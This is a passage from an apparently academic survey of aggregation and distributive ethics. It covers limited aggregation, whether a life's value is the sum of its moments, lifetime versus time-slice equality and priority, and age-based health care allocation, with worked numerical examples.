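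Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds replies of this kind convincing and points out that even utilitarians can make circular choices between pairs of options. Suppose candidates A, B and C compete for some good, and other people would be happiest if A got it, then B, then C. If C would be especially miserable at losing to A, a utilitarian should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. So circles in what we ought to choose are less worrying than circles in what is better. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, nevertheless argues that the circular pattern creates two problems for Voorhoeve's theory that his replies do not solve.

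Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the same conclusion about headaches by considering small risks. It seems better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. It also seems better for five million people to run that risk than to have a moderate headache for a day. Together these judgements imply that five million headaches are worse than one death. Norcross similarly argues that raising speed limits can seem worthwhile even though it causes a few deaths to make travel more convenient for many people. A critic can reply that drivers accept a small risk in exchange for their own convenience, whereas the person who dies to spare other people headaches gets nothing.

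### Mixed groups and combined choices

In the simplest examples, everyone in a group has the same claim. Real groups are usually mixed, and Tomlin shows that the procedure then becomes ambiguous, because we could compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side or with the strongest claim overall.

Suppose group A contains one person facing death, and group B contains five people who would each lose a leg. If a death counts for 100 and a leg for 21, then on the first reading we save B, by 105 to 100. Now suppose one person who would lose a finger, which counts for 6, joins A, and a billion such people join B. The finger claim in A competes only with legs, so it counts, and A's total rises to 106. The billion finger claims in B compete with a death, so we discard them, and B stays at 105. We must therefore switch to A, although B has gained a billion people with the same claim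 as A's newcomer. Tomlin objects that this treats equal claims unequally.

Comparing every claim with the strongest one on either side avoids this, but creates another problem. Suppose A contains 20 people who would each lose a finger, and B again contains the five who would lose a leg. A wins by 120 to 105, so a lifeboat crew sets off for A. The crew then learns that a dying person is also with group A. Compared with a death, the 20 fingers no longer count, so A's total falls to 100 and the crew has to turn around. Adding a person with a very strong claim to a group has given the crew a reason to abandon that group. It is hard to see how respect for the dying person could explain this, since they could be saved along with the others. Tomlin tries two more complicated readings, finds similar failures, and suspects that no reading can avoid both problems.

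Joe Horton raised a further difficulty in 2018, which he called a fatal dilemma. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, which appeared in print in 2025, presents it using hospital wards. Ward A has one dying man, B has five people who would each lose a leg, C has a hundred people facing paralysis, and D has a thousand people who would each lose a finger. Our strengths give these results:

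| Choice | Sums after discarding irrelevant claims | Save |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 100 or 105 | B |
| C or D | 5,000 or 6,000 | D |
| A or D | 100 or 0 | A |
| C or B | 5,000 or 105 | C |
| A and C, or B and D | 5,100 or 105 | A and C |

B and D each win in the first two rows but lose in the last, where we choose between the pairs. Some versions of limited aggregation would save B and D there too, by first comparing the five legs with the death and then the fingers with the paralysis. But these versions have a worse result. If the choice is between A and D, we save the dying man. Suppose the hundred people facing paralysis then join his side, and the five people who would lose a leg join the other. We would now have to let him die, even though his side gained more people than the other side did, and their claims are stronger.

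Hart agrees that this would be devastating, but thinks we can avoid it by matching each claim with the relevant claims closest to it in strength. The claims of the people facing paralysis then cancel out the claims of the people who would lose a leg. Nothing outweighs the death, so the fingers stay irrelevant and we save A and C. Hart also thinks this lets us give people better explanations, since it is easier to accept losing your leg because we saved others from paralysis than because we saved others' fingers.

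On this view, two groups' claims can each win when considered separately but lose when combined. Hart compares this to a football team that wins because its players work well together, although its opponents are better in every position. Claims can also affect one another, since saving someone's finger doesn't matter if they die. Horton tried to make such effects look absurd with an example of two pairs of buttons. In it, someone whose arms are too short to press a button in each pair at once should save B and then D, but someone with longer arms could save A and C. Hart replies that the choice should depend on whether pressing one button limits what we can do with the others, not on how long our arms are. If the choices are independent, we should make them separately.

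This answers the example about arms, but it has an odd consequence. When the choices are independent, we save B and D even though we could have saved A and C. If faulty wiring stops us from combining A with D or B with C, we have to save A and C instead. Removing two combinations that we wouldn't have chosen reverses our decision between the two that remain. Adding up all the claims favours B and D by 6,105 to 5,100 in both cases.

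Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, extended the attack to risky choices and series of decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replied that the same problems arise without risk, and that they depend on doubtful principles about how choices at different times must fit together. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defended limited aggregation against Tomlin's objections, and Mann (2026) continues to defend it as a middle position that makes sense of our judgements about both kinds of case. Limited aggregation fits the simple cases better than its rivals do, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that the right choice can depend on how we group claims or link decisions, which is a serious drawback in a theory meant to guide hospitals.

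### Other explanations of the transmitter room

Parfit thought we could explain why we should help Jones without giving up addition. Jones is much worse off than the viewers, so relieving his pain has greater moral priority. This explanation gives different results from Scanlon's when the people with smaller claims are badly off. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* gives the example of choosing between adding five years to the life of each of a million children with cancer and adding fifty years to the life of one adult. Helping the children seems clearly better, but we couldn't say so if we only compared single gains. The example is a weaker objection to Voorhoeve, since five years may well be relevant to fifty, and his procedure already gives more weight to people who are worse off.

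However, giving priority to the worse off does not protect Jones if the audience is large enough. Suppose his welfare is 4 without help and 54 with it, while each viewer is at 100 and would lose a tenth of a unit if we helped him. Under the square-root rule from the previous section, about 1,070 viewers are enough to outweigh his pain. With Atkinson's δ at 2, it takes about 23,000, which is still a small audience for a televised match. Protecting Jones from a billion viewers requires a δ of about 5.8, which is so high that no gain to Bob could make up for Ann's loss in the earlier example. Even then, a larger audience could outweigh Jones's pain.

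Defenders of addition can accept this and reply that our intuitions about such audiences are unreliable. People's reactions change little as the numbers grow, which is called scope insensitivity. A million viewers and a billion feel much the same, though the second audience loses a thousand times as much. If we can't grasp how much a billion small losses add up to, we may be wrong to feel confident that they could never outweigh Jones's pain.

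A critic can reply that we do respond to numbers when the claims are closer in strength, as when we choose between one death and many cases of paralysis. But three cases of paralysis were enough in our example, and anyone can imagine three people. Only the comparison with tiny losses requires us to imagine enormous numbers, which is where scope insensitivity should mislead us most. Still, Scanlon's argument depends on the claim that no viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones suffers, and that remains true however well we can picture the whole audience.

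## Whether the value of a life is the sum of its moments

Philosophers who object to adding welfare across people usually accept adding it across the moments of one life. Rawls did this when he contrasted one person with a society, and Parfit did when he added up each person's extra minutes. If the value of a life isn't the sum of its moments, utilitarians have a problem, because they need a number for each life before they can add lives together.

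The simplest way to get that number is to add up how well the person is doing at each time. If we divide a life into *n* equal periods and write *w*₁ for the person's welfare in the first period, *w*₂ for the second and so on, the additive view is:

lifetime welfare = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

On one view, lifetime welfare is the area under a curve of a person's welfare over time. Hedonists usually accept this view, but it doesn't require hedonism, since the curve could also reflect achievements or satisfied desires.

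Part of the appeal of summing a life's moments comes from temporal neutrality, the principle that the timing of a good or bad period doesn't in itself affect how much it contributes to the value of a life. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, credits the standard statement to Sidgwick, who wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". Rawls agreed. Neutrality rules out giving less weight to old age just because it comes later, but it doesn't require addition. Multiplying the values of the moments, or judging a life by its worst period, would also ignore the order in which things happen.

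For the value of a life to be a sum, the value of each period must also be independent of the others. Broome, in *The value of living longer*, defines this condition for whole populations and calls it separability of times. It holds if we can value people's welfare at one time without knowing their welfare at other times, and these values together determine the value of the whole. For a single life, it implies that if two possible lives differ only between the ages of 30 and 40, we can say which is better without knowing about the childhood they share.

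Given independence, at least three periods and some technical assumptions, the value of a life is a sum of numbers, one for each period. If neutrality also holds, the same level of welfare gets the same number in every period. This is Fleming's theorem applied to times instead of people. Again, the numbers need not rise in a straight line with welfare, so the additive view also needs the claim that an extra unit of welfare adds as much to a life in a good year as in a bad one.

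### Two lives with the same total

Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), argues that the value of a life is not the sum of the values of its moments. He describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and leads, after many setbacks, to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in disaster and a miserable old age. We can suppose that every moment in one life has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other.

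Suppose welfare over four periods is 2, 4, 6, 8 in an improving life and 8, 6, 4, 2 in a declining one. Both add up to 20, yet Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better. Temkin, whom Dorsey quotes, points out that on the additive view the declining life would even be the better one if it ended slightly less badly. A final period of 3 instead of 2 would raise its total to 21.

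Michael Slote suggested that later goods count for more, after comparing a politician who wins power late in life with one who wins it young and soon loses it for good. If we multiplied the welfare in the four periods by 1, 2, 3 and 4, the improving life would score 60 and the declining one 40. Velleman agrees that the late success seems more fortunate, but he attributes this to how the success relates to the rest of the life, not to its timing. A politician who knew only that he could have ten successful years in either his thirties or his fifties would probably not care much which. He would care if he learned that the later success would complete a long climb and the earlier one would come just before a fall.

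Velleman concludes that what an event adds to a life depends on its meaning, which later events can change. If a politician wins an election after years of struggle, the victory makes the struggle worthwhile. If he had won the lottery and retired instead, he might have been just as well off from day to day, but his efforts would have been unnecessary. Ten unhappy years of marriage might end in divorce and a happy second marriage, or the couple might work through their problems and become happy together. The ten years are equally bad at the time either way, but Velleman thinks they spoil a person's life less if the couple stay together.

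If he is right, the argument from the separateness of persons needs correcting, because whether a later gain makes up for an earlier loss in the same life depends on how the two are connected as well as on their size.

Velleman also objects that, on the additive view, welfare in childhood limits how good or bad the whole life can be. If a life has four periods, each worth between 0 and 10, one that starts at 8 must total between 8 and 38, while one that starts at 2 must total between 2 and 32. He thinks nobody reads the first chapters of a biography as setting such limits. This objection seems weaker than his examples. Someone with a miserable childhood can still have a very good life, but it is not absurd to say that the same life would have been better with a happy childhood.

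### Extra welfare, or something other than welfare

A defender of the additive view can reply that we haven't really imagined equal totals. We may assume that adults feel success and failure more deeply than children do, or that the person in the declining life spends old age regretting what they have lost. Regret lowers welfare when it is felt, so the totals should already include it, but we might count it again without noticing.

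Velleman answers that people who prefer the improving life say that it is better for a life to improve, not that the best retirement is better than the best childhood. What they say is only weak evidence, because people often don't know where their preferences come from. Dorsey tries to remove the regret by imagining a disgraced football star who doesn't care that he was once better off. Dorsey still thinks the downfall matters to how good the man's life was.

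Another reply is that we prefer the improving life for some reason other than the person's welfare. We might admire it more or find it a better story. King (2018) treats a person's well-being at a time and the goodness of their whole life as distinct values. A utilitarian could accept this distinction and say that only well-being should count in the sum.

Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, reply similarly to Dorsey's example of Albert, a physicist who dies a year before finishing his life's work. It seems good if a student finishes it for him, but they suggest that the value lies partly in the physics and in what the project means to the student, rather than in any benefit to Albert. This reply is more convincing for Albert than for the marriage, because people who wish their first marriage had worked out usually want something for themselves, and it is hard to see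 what else of value is at stake.

### Long-term projects

Dorsey thinks a life's shape matters only as a sign of whether its long-term projects succeeded, since they often succeed in lives that improve and fail in lives that decline. To test this, he looks for cases in which welfare rises or falls without any project at stake. Suppose he has a great night on Friday, feels terrible on Saturday and feels slightly better on Sunday. He doubts that the weekend would have been better if he had felt terrible on Friday, felt slightly better on Saturday and had the great night on Sunday.

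Dorsey also imagines two people who spend their whole lives attached to machines that give them pleasure. One machine gradually increases the pleasure and the other gradually reduces it, but the totals are the same. He thinks the order makes no difference to how good these lives are. The machines are a better test than the weekends, since the shape of three days might matter too little for us to notice.

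On this account, we can't tell which life is better from the sequences (2, 4, 6, 8) and (8, 6, 4, 2) alone. Dorsey compares a baseball manager who won the World Series in his seventies with a football player whose career peaked at 33. Both achieved what they set out to do, and Dorsey sees no reason to prefer the manager's life just because its best years came later.

Dorsey also argues that the importance of projects does not refute the additive view, because a person's earlier efforts can affect how good a later moment is for them. Velleman assumed that a person's welfare at a time depends only on what is happening then. Dorsey thinks the moment of winning the Heisman Trophy, an award for college football players, is less good for someone who wanders into the theatre and happens to win it than for a player who had worked towards it for years. If earlier efforts make each of the last two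 periods of the improving life worth one more unit, its values become (2, 4, 7, 9), which total 22, and the additive view ranks it above the declining life.

Brown objects in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* that this changes the example. If the original numbers left out the value of completing projects, the totals were never equal, and preferring the improving life was never a puzzle. If the numbers included it, the totals are equal and the additive view still implies that the lives are equally good. Brown also doubts that the future can affect how well someone is doing now. Suppose the trophy winner behaves so insufferably at a party a year later that all their friends leave them. If this makes the victory worth less, the winner was worse off on the night of the award than anyone could have known.

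Hersch and Weltman avoid this by counting only a person's past and what they could expect of the future. An athlete's training is then good for her if she could expect it to help her win, whether or not she does. They also deny that a life's slope can change while its total stays the same, because each period's value already reflects what came before it and what the person could expect next.

These proposals keep the sum but lose much of its usefulness, because we can no longer find the value of a life by measuring each period separately. To measure one period, we have to know about others. Broome raises a similar worry about values that seem to belong to a whole rather than its parts. We can always divide such a value among the parts, but this helps us find the total only if we can work out each part's share independently.

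### Haydn and the oyster

Another problem for the additive view concerns the length of a life rather than its shape. Crisp describes it in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), in a passage reproduced on BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*. An angel offers a soul waiting in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth, that of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and honour, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

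Suppose Haydn's welfare is 100 a year, for a total of 7,700 over his life, and the oyster's is 0.01 a year. On the additive view, the oyster's life is as good as Haydn's if it lasts 770,000 years, and better if it lasts longer. This resembles the repugnant conclusion, with more time in place of more people. Kraut (2024) recounts that the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart had earlier compared an oyster-like life with a human one. McTaggart accepted that the oyster-like life would be better if it were long enough, however wonderful the human life was.

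Hersch and Weltman suggest giving much higher numbers to the moments of an excellent life, but a long enough oyster life would still catch up. If Haydn's welfare is a million a year, the oyster needs 7.7 billion years, and the angel can offer more than that. They also suggest that the oyster may have no welfare to add up if welfare consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship. But this implies that an hour of mild pleasure is worth nothing to whoever has it, which is hard to believe.

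We could instead say that faint pleasures add less the more of them a life already contains. If each century of the oyster's life added half as much as the one before, the total could never reach twice the value of the first century. But the value of a century would then depend on how many came before it, so we would have to give up independence between periods.

A defender of the additive view can also accept McTaggart's conclusion and distrust our reaction to such a large number, as in the case of the huge television audience. Our reaction may also come from imagining boredom, which the oyster never feels.

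### Averaging over a life

Dividing the total by the length of the life avoids the problem. Haydn averages 100 units a year and the oyster averages a hundredth of a unit, however long it lives. Averaging still ignores the shape of a life, since (2, 4, 6, 8) and (8, 6, 4, 2) both average 5.

Averaging also implies that an enjoyable period can make a life worse. Suppose a woman has lived three periods at 8 and could live a fourth at 7. The fourth would raise her total from 24 to 31 but lower her average from 8 to 7.75. If the average measures how good her life is, it would be better for her to die before the fourth period, even though she would enjoy it. By the same measure, a man whose life has averaged −10 would benefit from another year of misery at −9. The average rule has the same implications for adding people, but they seem even worse here, because the person who would lose the good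 years already exists.

Averaging also requires deciding which times to count. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, describes Rip, who is extremely well off as a child and as an adult but spends a very long time unconscious in between. If Rip's welfare is zero while he is unconscious, a long enough sleep makes his average very low. Bramble finds this implausible and thinks Rip has no level of welfare during those years. Leaving those years out would protect Rip's average, but the average would still fall for the woman whose last years are merely good.

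One compromise applies Blackorby and colleagues' threshold to years instead of people, subtracting, say, 1 unit from each year's welfare. The oyster's life then loses 0.99 units of value every year, so living longer can't make it better than Haydn's. But extra years at 0.5 would also make a person's life worse, even though those years are good for them.

### What utilitarians should add across people

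If the additive view is true, utilitarians can add welfare in any order. They can total the welfare in each person's life and then add the lives together, or total everyone's welfare in each year and then add the years. Broome calls the resulting theory "complete utilitarianism", since it adds up all the welfare that anyone has at any time.

If Velleman is right, this total can be the same in two societies even when every life is better in one of them. Suppose four people are always alive in a society, each in a different quarter of life, and a new person is born whenever the oldest dies. In one such society, everyone's welfare rises over the four quarters of life, from 2 to 4, 6 and then 8, while in another it falls from 8 to 6, 4 and then 2. At any time, the people alive in each society are at 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the total is always 20. But if lives that improve are better, every life is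 better in the first society. A utilitarian could still value each life as a whole and add up those values, but would need to follow people over time to do so.

Broome compares two populations that always have two members, all equally well off, but people live twice as long in one as in the other. Over 160 years, for example, one might contain four lives of 80 years and the other eight lives of 40. Complete utilitarianism ranks the two equally because they contain the same total years of life. Broome thinks the population with longer lives is clearly better, and therefore rejects separability of times. A determined utilitarian could accept the tie, since the shorter lives allow more people to live.

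Averaging welfare within each life and then adding the averages across people gives a much less attractive result. If everyone's welfare is always 5, the four long lives total 20 and the eight short ones total 40. A utilitarian who used this method would consider replacing each long life with two lives half as long an improvement.

The additive view also affects decisions about health. Health economists often count quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life weighted by health. Herlitz criticizes a proposal to give priority to people with the lowest lifetime totals of these years. He argues that the proposal wrongly assumes a period of ill health makes the same difference to how well off someone is, whatever the rest of their life is like.

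Bramble thinks that only changes to whole lives matter, and uses this to explain why no number of mild headaches is worse than an early death. He argues that a short headache makes someone worse off for a while but doesn't make their life as a whole any worse, so there is nothing to add up. A utilitarian could then keep adding lives together without accepting Norcross's conclusion that enough headaches can outweigh a death. But if no extra headache ever made a life worse, someone who had one every day would have just as good a life as someone who never had any. To avoid this, Bramble would have to say that some headaches do make a life worse, and enough people having those headaches could again outweigh a death.

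## Whether fairness concerns whole lives or stages of life

Utilitarians who accept the additive view can add up welfare in any order, but anyone who cares about how it is distributed has to decide whether to compare whole lives or moments. Suppose Ann and Bob live through the same two periods. Ann's welfare is 9 and then 1, and Bob's is 1 and then 9. Their whole lives are equal, since each totals 10, but at any particular time one person is far worse off than the other.

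On the lifetime view, fairness concerns how people's whole lives compare. Nagel held that an egalitarian principle applies to the quality of lives from birth to death, not to who gets what at a given moment, and Rawls made a similar assumption. Gosseries (2023), in *Complete Life Equality, Sufficiency And Efficiency*, notes that applying this view requires both looking back and forecasting, since some people have lived most of their lives and others have most of theirs ahead.

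The main argument for the lifetime view is that a good period can make up for a bad one in the same life, but not in someone else's. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, develops it with a case about Keith and Jarrell. Suppose (the numbers are not Adler's) that Keith's welfare is 25 this year and will be 4 next year, while Jarrell's is 4 this year. We can take 9 units from Keith now and give 7 either to Jarrell now or to Keith next year. If we apply the square-root rule to each year separately, Keith's loss counts for 1 and the gain counts for about 1.32, whoever receives it, so both transfers are equally good improvements. But the transfer within Keith's life only leaves him 2 units worse off overall, while whether the transfer to Jarrell is fair surely depends on how the rest of their lives have gone.

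Adler also doubts that we can always say how well off someone is at a moment. If one man has just adopted a goal and another is working towards a different one, we can't judge who is doing better in terms of achievement from that moment alone, because the answer depends on what happens later. Comparing five-year stages would reduce the problem, but it seems arbitrary whether a stage runs from 21 to 25 or from 22 to 26. The objection is weaker for pain, which is bad when it happens whatever comes later, and most of the cases against the lifetime view involve pain or deprivation.

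### People who take turns

McKerlie raised the problem in 1989 by imagining a city whose young people live well while its old people are crammed into poor retirement homes. The old lived just as well when they were young, and the young will end up in the same homes, so everyone's life as a whole is equally good. Temkin imagined two men modelled on the biblical Job. For forty years one is healthy, rich and loved while the other is a sick and bereaved beggar, and then they change places for the rest of their lives. Both philosophers thought the inequality in such cases was objectionable in some way, even though the whole lives are equally good.

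Other features of the stories may explain this reaction. Huemer (2003), in *Non-Egalitarianism*, points out that God makes Temkin's beggar suffer for no apparent reason, which would be unjust even if the other man did not exist. Huemer sees no unfairness in an imagined case where someone with a fixed amount of welfare to hand out gives each of two people a turn at having more. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure suggests that the trouble with the city is segregation and unequal status. Her explanation seems right for another of McKerlie's examples, in which two groups take turns dominating each other, since taking turns does not make domination acceptable. But it leaves open whether unequal welfare would be unfair without domination.

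On the simultaneous-segments view, we measure inequality by adding up the gaps between people at each time, which gives 8 + 8 = 16 for Ann and Bob. But the total would also be 16 if Ann were at 9 in both periods and Bob at 1 in both. Being permanently worse off would then be no more unequal than taking turns, which Huemer thinks few egalitarians would accept. He also borrows an example from McKerlie in which two people have dentist's appointments on the same day, one at 10:30 and the other at 11:00. The simultaneous-segments view implies that one of them has a reason to reschedule so that they suffer at the same time.

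Galanis and Veneziani, in *Equality of when?*, also examine a view that compares corresponding stages of life, such as one person's old age with another's. This avoids the problem of timing, but it implies that nothing is wrong with McKerlie's city, where everybody's old age is equally bad. *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003) defends comparing people's best periods with each other, then their second-best periods, and so on down to the worst. Ann and Bob then count as equal, although either would be unequal to someone with a welfare level of 5 in both periods. On this view, the way welfare is spread over a life can be objectionable, but taking turns at being better off is not.

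### The gap or the low point

In *Equality, Priority, and Time*, Kappel (1997) argues that if we take these cases seriously, they support priority for the worse off rather than equality. We can test this by adding 100 to every number, so that Ann is at 109 and then 101, and Bob is at 101 and then 109. The gap is still 8 at every time, but it is hard to be troubled by it. The original case probably seemed bad because someone was always at 1. Equality at each time also faces the levelling-down objection, because we could achieve it by lowering whoever is at 9 to 1.

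On the time-slice priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is at the time they receive it. The view gives no reason to reschedule dental appointments so that people are in pain at the same time, because the importance of relieving one person's pain doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing. McKerlie's *Priority and Time* (1997) adds that the view doesn't require us to choose between comparing simultaneous and corresponding stages of lives. McKerlie also denies that it favours the present. It would favour relieving one person's severe pain next year over relieving another's milder pain today. His *Dimensions of Equality* (2001) argues that priority is easier to apply to particular times than equality is.

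The time-slice view can conflict with lifetime priority, which applies the same weighting to each person's lifetime total. Suppose Cara's welfare was 36 in the past and is 1 now, while Dev's was 4 and is 9 now. We can raise the present welfare of one of them by 3 units.

| Rule | Value of helping Cara | Value of helping Dev | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slice priority | √4 − √1 = 1.00 | √12 − √9 ≈ 0.46 | Cara |
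| Lifetime priority | √40 − √37 ≈ 0.24 | √16 − √13 ≈ 0.39 | Dev |
| Total welfare | 3 | 3 | Either |

McKerlie describes a way to combine the two kinds of priority. We convert the welfare in each period into its moral value, add these up for each life, and then give priority to lives with a low total. If we use the square root at both steps, helping Cara raises her sum from 7 to 8, and helping Dev raises his from 5 to about 5.46. The final gains are about 0.18 for Cara and 0.10 for Dev, so Cara still comes first, though by a smaller ratio than on the time-slice view alone.

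Adler replies that the lifetime view can explain many of our judgements about people like Cara. In one of McKerlie's examples, immigrants who grew up in extreme poverty now own shops in a neighbourhood where the residents are poorer than they are. McKerlie thinks the residents' present poverty gives them a special claim to help, even if their lives have been better overall. On Adler's account, the residents may get more welfare from the same amount of money, which could well be why we favour them. Relieving a given amount of pain may likewise do more good for someone in severe pain. But this kind of explanation doesn't apply to Cara and Dev, who by stipulation would each gain 3 units of welfare.

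A less attractive consequence of applying the time-slice view within a life is that it can favour a change that leaves everyone with less lifetime welfare. If Ann and Bob each had 4.5 in both periods instead of taking turns, each of their lives would total 9 instead of 10, but the sum of the square roots for every person and period would rise from 8 to about 8.49. McKerlie is willing to apply priority within a life, because a person might reasonably care more about relieving intense pain than about a larger reduction in milder pain at another time. Adler could answer that intense pain must then lower that person's lifetime welfare by more than we assumed. This answer seems convincing when the person would choose to relieve the intense pain, but not when they would rather have the larger total.

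### If personal identity is less deep than we think

The lifetime view assumes that the same person receives both the good years and the bad ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, many of which weaken over the years. He considered burdening a child to benefit the adult that child becomes, and suggested that we might come to see the adult as almost a different person. Principles of distribution would then apply within a life as well as between lives. Cara's good years would also make up for less of her present misery if they belonged to a self she is hardly connected to.

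Parfit also described an opposite effect. If there is less to personal identity than we thought, the unity of each life may matter less, and so may the boundaries between lives. We would then have less reason to care who receives a benefit, or how well off they are, and more reason to judge benefits by their size, as utilitarians do. Someone who drew this conclusion would be indifferent between Cara and Dev. We therefore can't tell from Parfit's account of identity alone whether to extend distributive principles or give them less weight.

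McKerlie doubts that the account has to weaken them. It would weaken them only if we had thought identity mattered because it was something more than the connections between a person's experiences. People who always valued the unity of a life for its memories and plans have no reason to value it less when they learn that identity consists of such things.

Adler replies to the claim that weak connections prevent compensation. Cara may think and feel differently now, but she can still recognize her earlier years as her own. Adler contrasts this with the case of a farmer who can feed only one of two cows this week. Harry has always eaten well, but Iris has not. Harry's past meals don't compensate him for being hungry now, because as far as we can tell cows have no sense of their own past. Compensation then depends on a sense of one's own past, which people with advanced dementia or profound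 amnesia may lack, so the lifetime view is harder to apply to them. Adler also suggests treating a disconnected life as worse for the person who lives it. That would lower Cara's total of 37, but perhaps not to Dev's 13.

### From neutrality within a life to neutrality between lives

Huemer argues that nobody should value equality of welfare between people in itself. His argument starts from a claim that many egalitarians accept, which is that it doesn't matter how evenly a person's welfare is spread over their life. We can set it out with three possible worlds, using smaller numbers than his:

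| World | Ann | Bob | Total | Lifetime priority | Time-slice priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 20 | 6.32 | 8.94 |
| 2 | 9, then 1 | 1, then 9 | 20 | 6.32 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 9, then 9 | 1, then 1 | 20 | 5.66 | 8.00 |

1. Worlds 1 and 2 are equally good. Ann's life totals 10 in both, and so does Bob's, and spreading welfare evenly within a life has no value in itself.
2. The first half of world 2 is exactly like the first half of world 3, so these halves are equally good.
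3. The second half of world 2 differs from the first only in who is at 9 and who is at 1, so it is just as good. The two halves of world 3 are identical. All four halves therefore have the same value.
4. The value of a world is the sum of the values of its halves, so worlds 2 and 3 are equally good.
5. Therefore worlds 1 and 3 are equally good, although in world 3 Ann has 18 and Bob has 2.

An egalitarian who accepts the lifetime view should reject step 4. Each half of world 2 is unequal, but the two inequalities cancel out over the whole, so the inequality of the whole isn't the sum of the inequality in its parts. If inequality makes a world worse, then the value of the whole needn't be the sum of the values of its halves either. Huemer agrees that this is the most natural reply, so he offers a separate defence of adding up values over time.

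Suppose Ann and Bob have lived half their lives, and Ann has had 9 units of welfare and Bob 1. In the second half, we can give Ann 1 and Bob 9, or give Ann 9 and Bob 2. If we look only at the second half, the second option is better, because it has a higher total and a slightly smaller gap. But over their whole lives it leaves Ann with 18 and Bob with 3, and an egalitarian choosing at the start would have preferred the first option, which gives them 10 each. Huemer finds it absurd that the right answer should depend on when we choose.

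An egalitarian can avoid the inconsistency by always judging the whole history, which means giving Bob his turn no matter when we make the choice. Huemer objects that this conflicts with the plausible rule that we should do whatever makes the future best. He thinks you shouldn't do something that would make the rest of your life worse, even if it would make your life as a whole better. That is a fair point about a single life. But anyone who thinks past misfortune can strengthen a person's claim already rejects the rule, since it forbids compensating Bob if doing so would reduce future welfare at all. A lifetime egalitarian therefore gives up little by rejecting step 4.

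Lifetime prioritarians reject the same step because they rank world 3 below world 2, as the scores in the table show. Time-slice prioritarians accept it but reject step 1, since they prefer steady lives to uneven ones. Their view also commits them to ranking worlds 2 and 3 equally, so they must say that it is no worse for Bob to be at the bottom throughout his life than for him and Ann to take turns. This seems a good reason not to rely on time-slice priority alone.

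### Age and health care

Health services face this choice whenever they decide how much a patient's age should count. A common argument for favouring the young is that everyone should have "fair innings", meaning a reasonable share of life. On the version Gosseries describes, a certain number of years, perhaps 70, is enough for life's main accomplishments, and people who have reached that age have a much weaker claim to life-prolonging treatment. The health economist Alan Williams proposed in 1997 weighting health gains by people's expected lifetime totals of quality-adjusted life-years, with more weight for those who would fall short of a normal share.

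A concave function can favour people with shorter lives without a sudden change at 70. *Integrating equity and productivity in health evaluation* (2026) applies such a function to lifetimes measured in years at full health and maximal productivity. If the function is the square root and every year meets that standard, ten more years count for about 0.85 for someone who would otherwise die at 30, and about 0.58 for someone who would otherwise die at 70.

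Comparing lifetime totals can give troubling results for people who are ill now. *Health(care) and the temporal subject* describes Adali, who spends forty years in very poor health, at 0.2 quality-adjusted life-years per year, and the next forty at 0.8. Bilal is in full health for forty years, then has an accident that leaves him at 0.1 for the next forty. Their lifetime totals are 8 + 32 = 40 for Adali and 40 + 4 = 44 for Bilal. If we could treat only one of them at 40, lifetime equality and lifetime priority would both give us a reason to choose Adali and none to choose Bilal. Davies claims only that Bilal's bleak future gives him some claim to priority, even if Adali's is stronger. That is hard to deny, and unlike McKerlie's city, the example doesn't involve segregation or disrespect.

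The philosopher Norman Daniels tried to solve the problem by treating age groups as stages of a single life. In his prudential lifespan account, he asks how people would spread a limited amount of health care over their own lives if they did not know how old they were. They must assume they will live through every stage under the arrangement they choose. They might accept less care in old age in return for more when young, which would improve their chances of growing old. Since everyone ages, a policy that favours the young need not favour some people over others, as long as each generation is treated the same way at each age.

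McKerlie and the bioethicist Nancy Jecker worry that this reasoning would permit terrible hardship in old age. If people care only about their lifetime totals, they will prefer welfare of 9 in youth and 1 in old age to welfare of 4 throughout. Bidadanure replies that it would be imprudent to leave any stage of life without enough to live decently. Davies doubts that prudence can guarantee this, because some people would accept a miserable old age for a better youth. Requiring people to imagine living through every stage also makes it easy to overlook those with incurable illnesses who will die young. The account therefore seems better suited to sharing care between age groups than to comparing people whose lives differ in length.

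Davies would instead give people a much stronger claim to care whenever their health falls below a minimum, however good the rest of their lives are. For pain, the minimum might be the point at which it becomes unbearable. Other claims can outweigh this one, and it doesn't entitle anyone to compensation for past suffering. People can have it even when they are responsible for their condition, so a motorcyclist who crashes without a helmet still has a claim to emergency treatment. As with any threshold, we have to explain why a small difference in health should make a large difference to a person's claim. Davies answers that some needs can be fully met, and that someone whose severe pain has gone no longer has that reason to ask for help.

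Bidadanure wants to guarantee more than basic needs at every age, including the range of opportunities normal for that age. Gosseries accepts a guarantee of basic needs, even if it increases inequality between whole lives, but resists the higher guarantee because the middle-aged would probably have to pay for it, which could prevent them from living as they had planned. An aspiring footballer and someone who plants slow-growing trees also need very different opportunities at different ages. Gosseries would rather give people an occasional chance to start again when their aims have changed.

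Claims to a basic minimum must still be weighed against the claims of people whose lives have been worse overall. Davies rejects giving either kind of claim absolute priority or using one only to break ties, and would balance them in the overall health budget rather than patient by patient.

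## Fair chances and fair outcomes when results are uncertain

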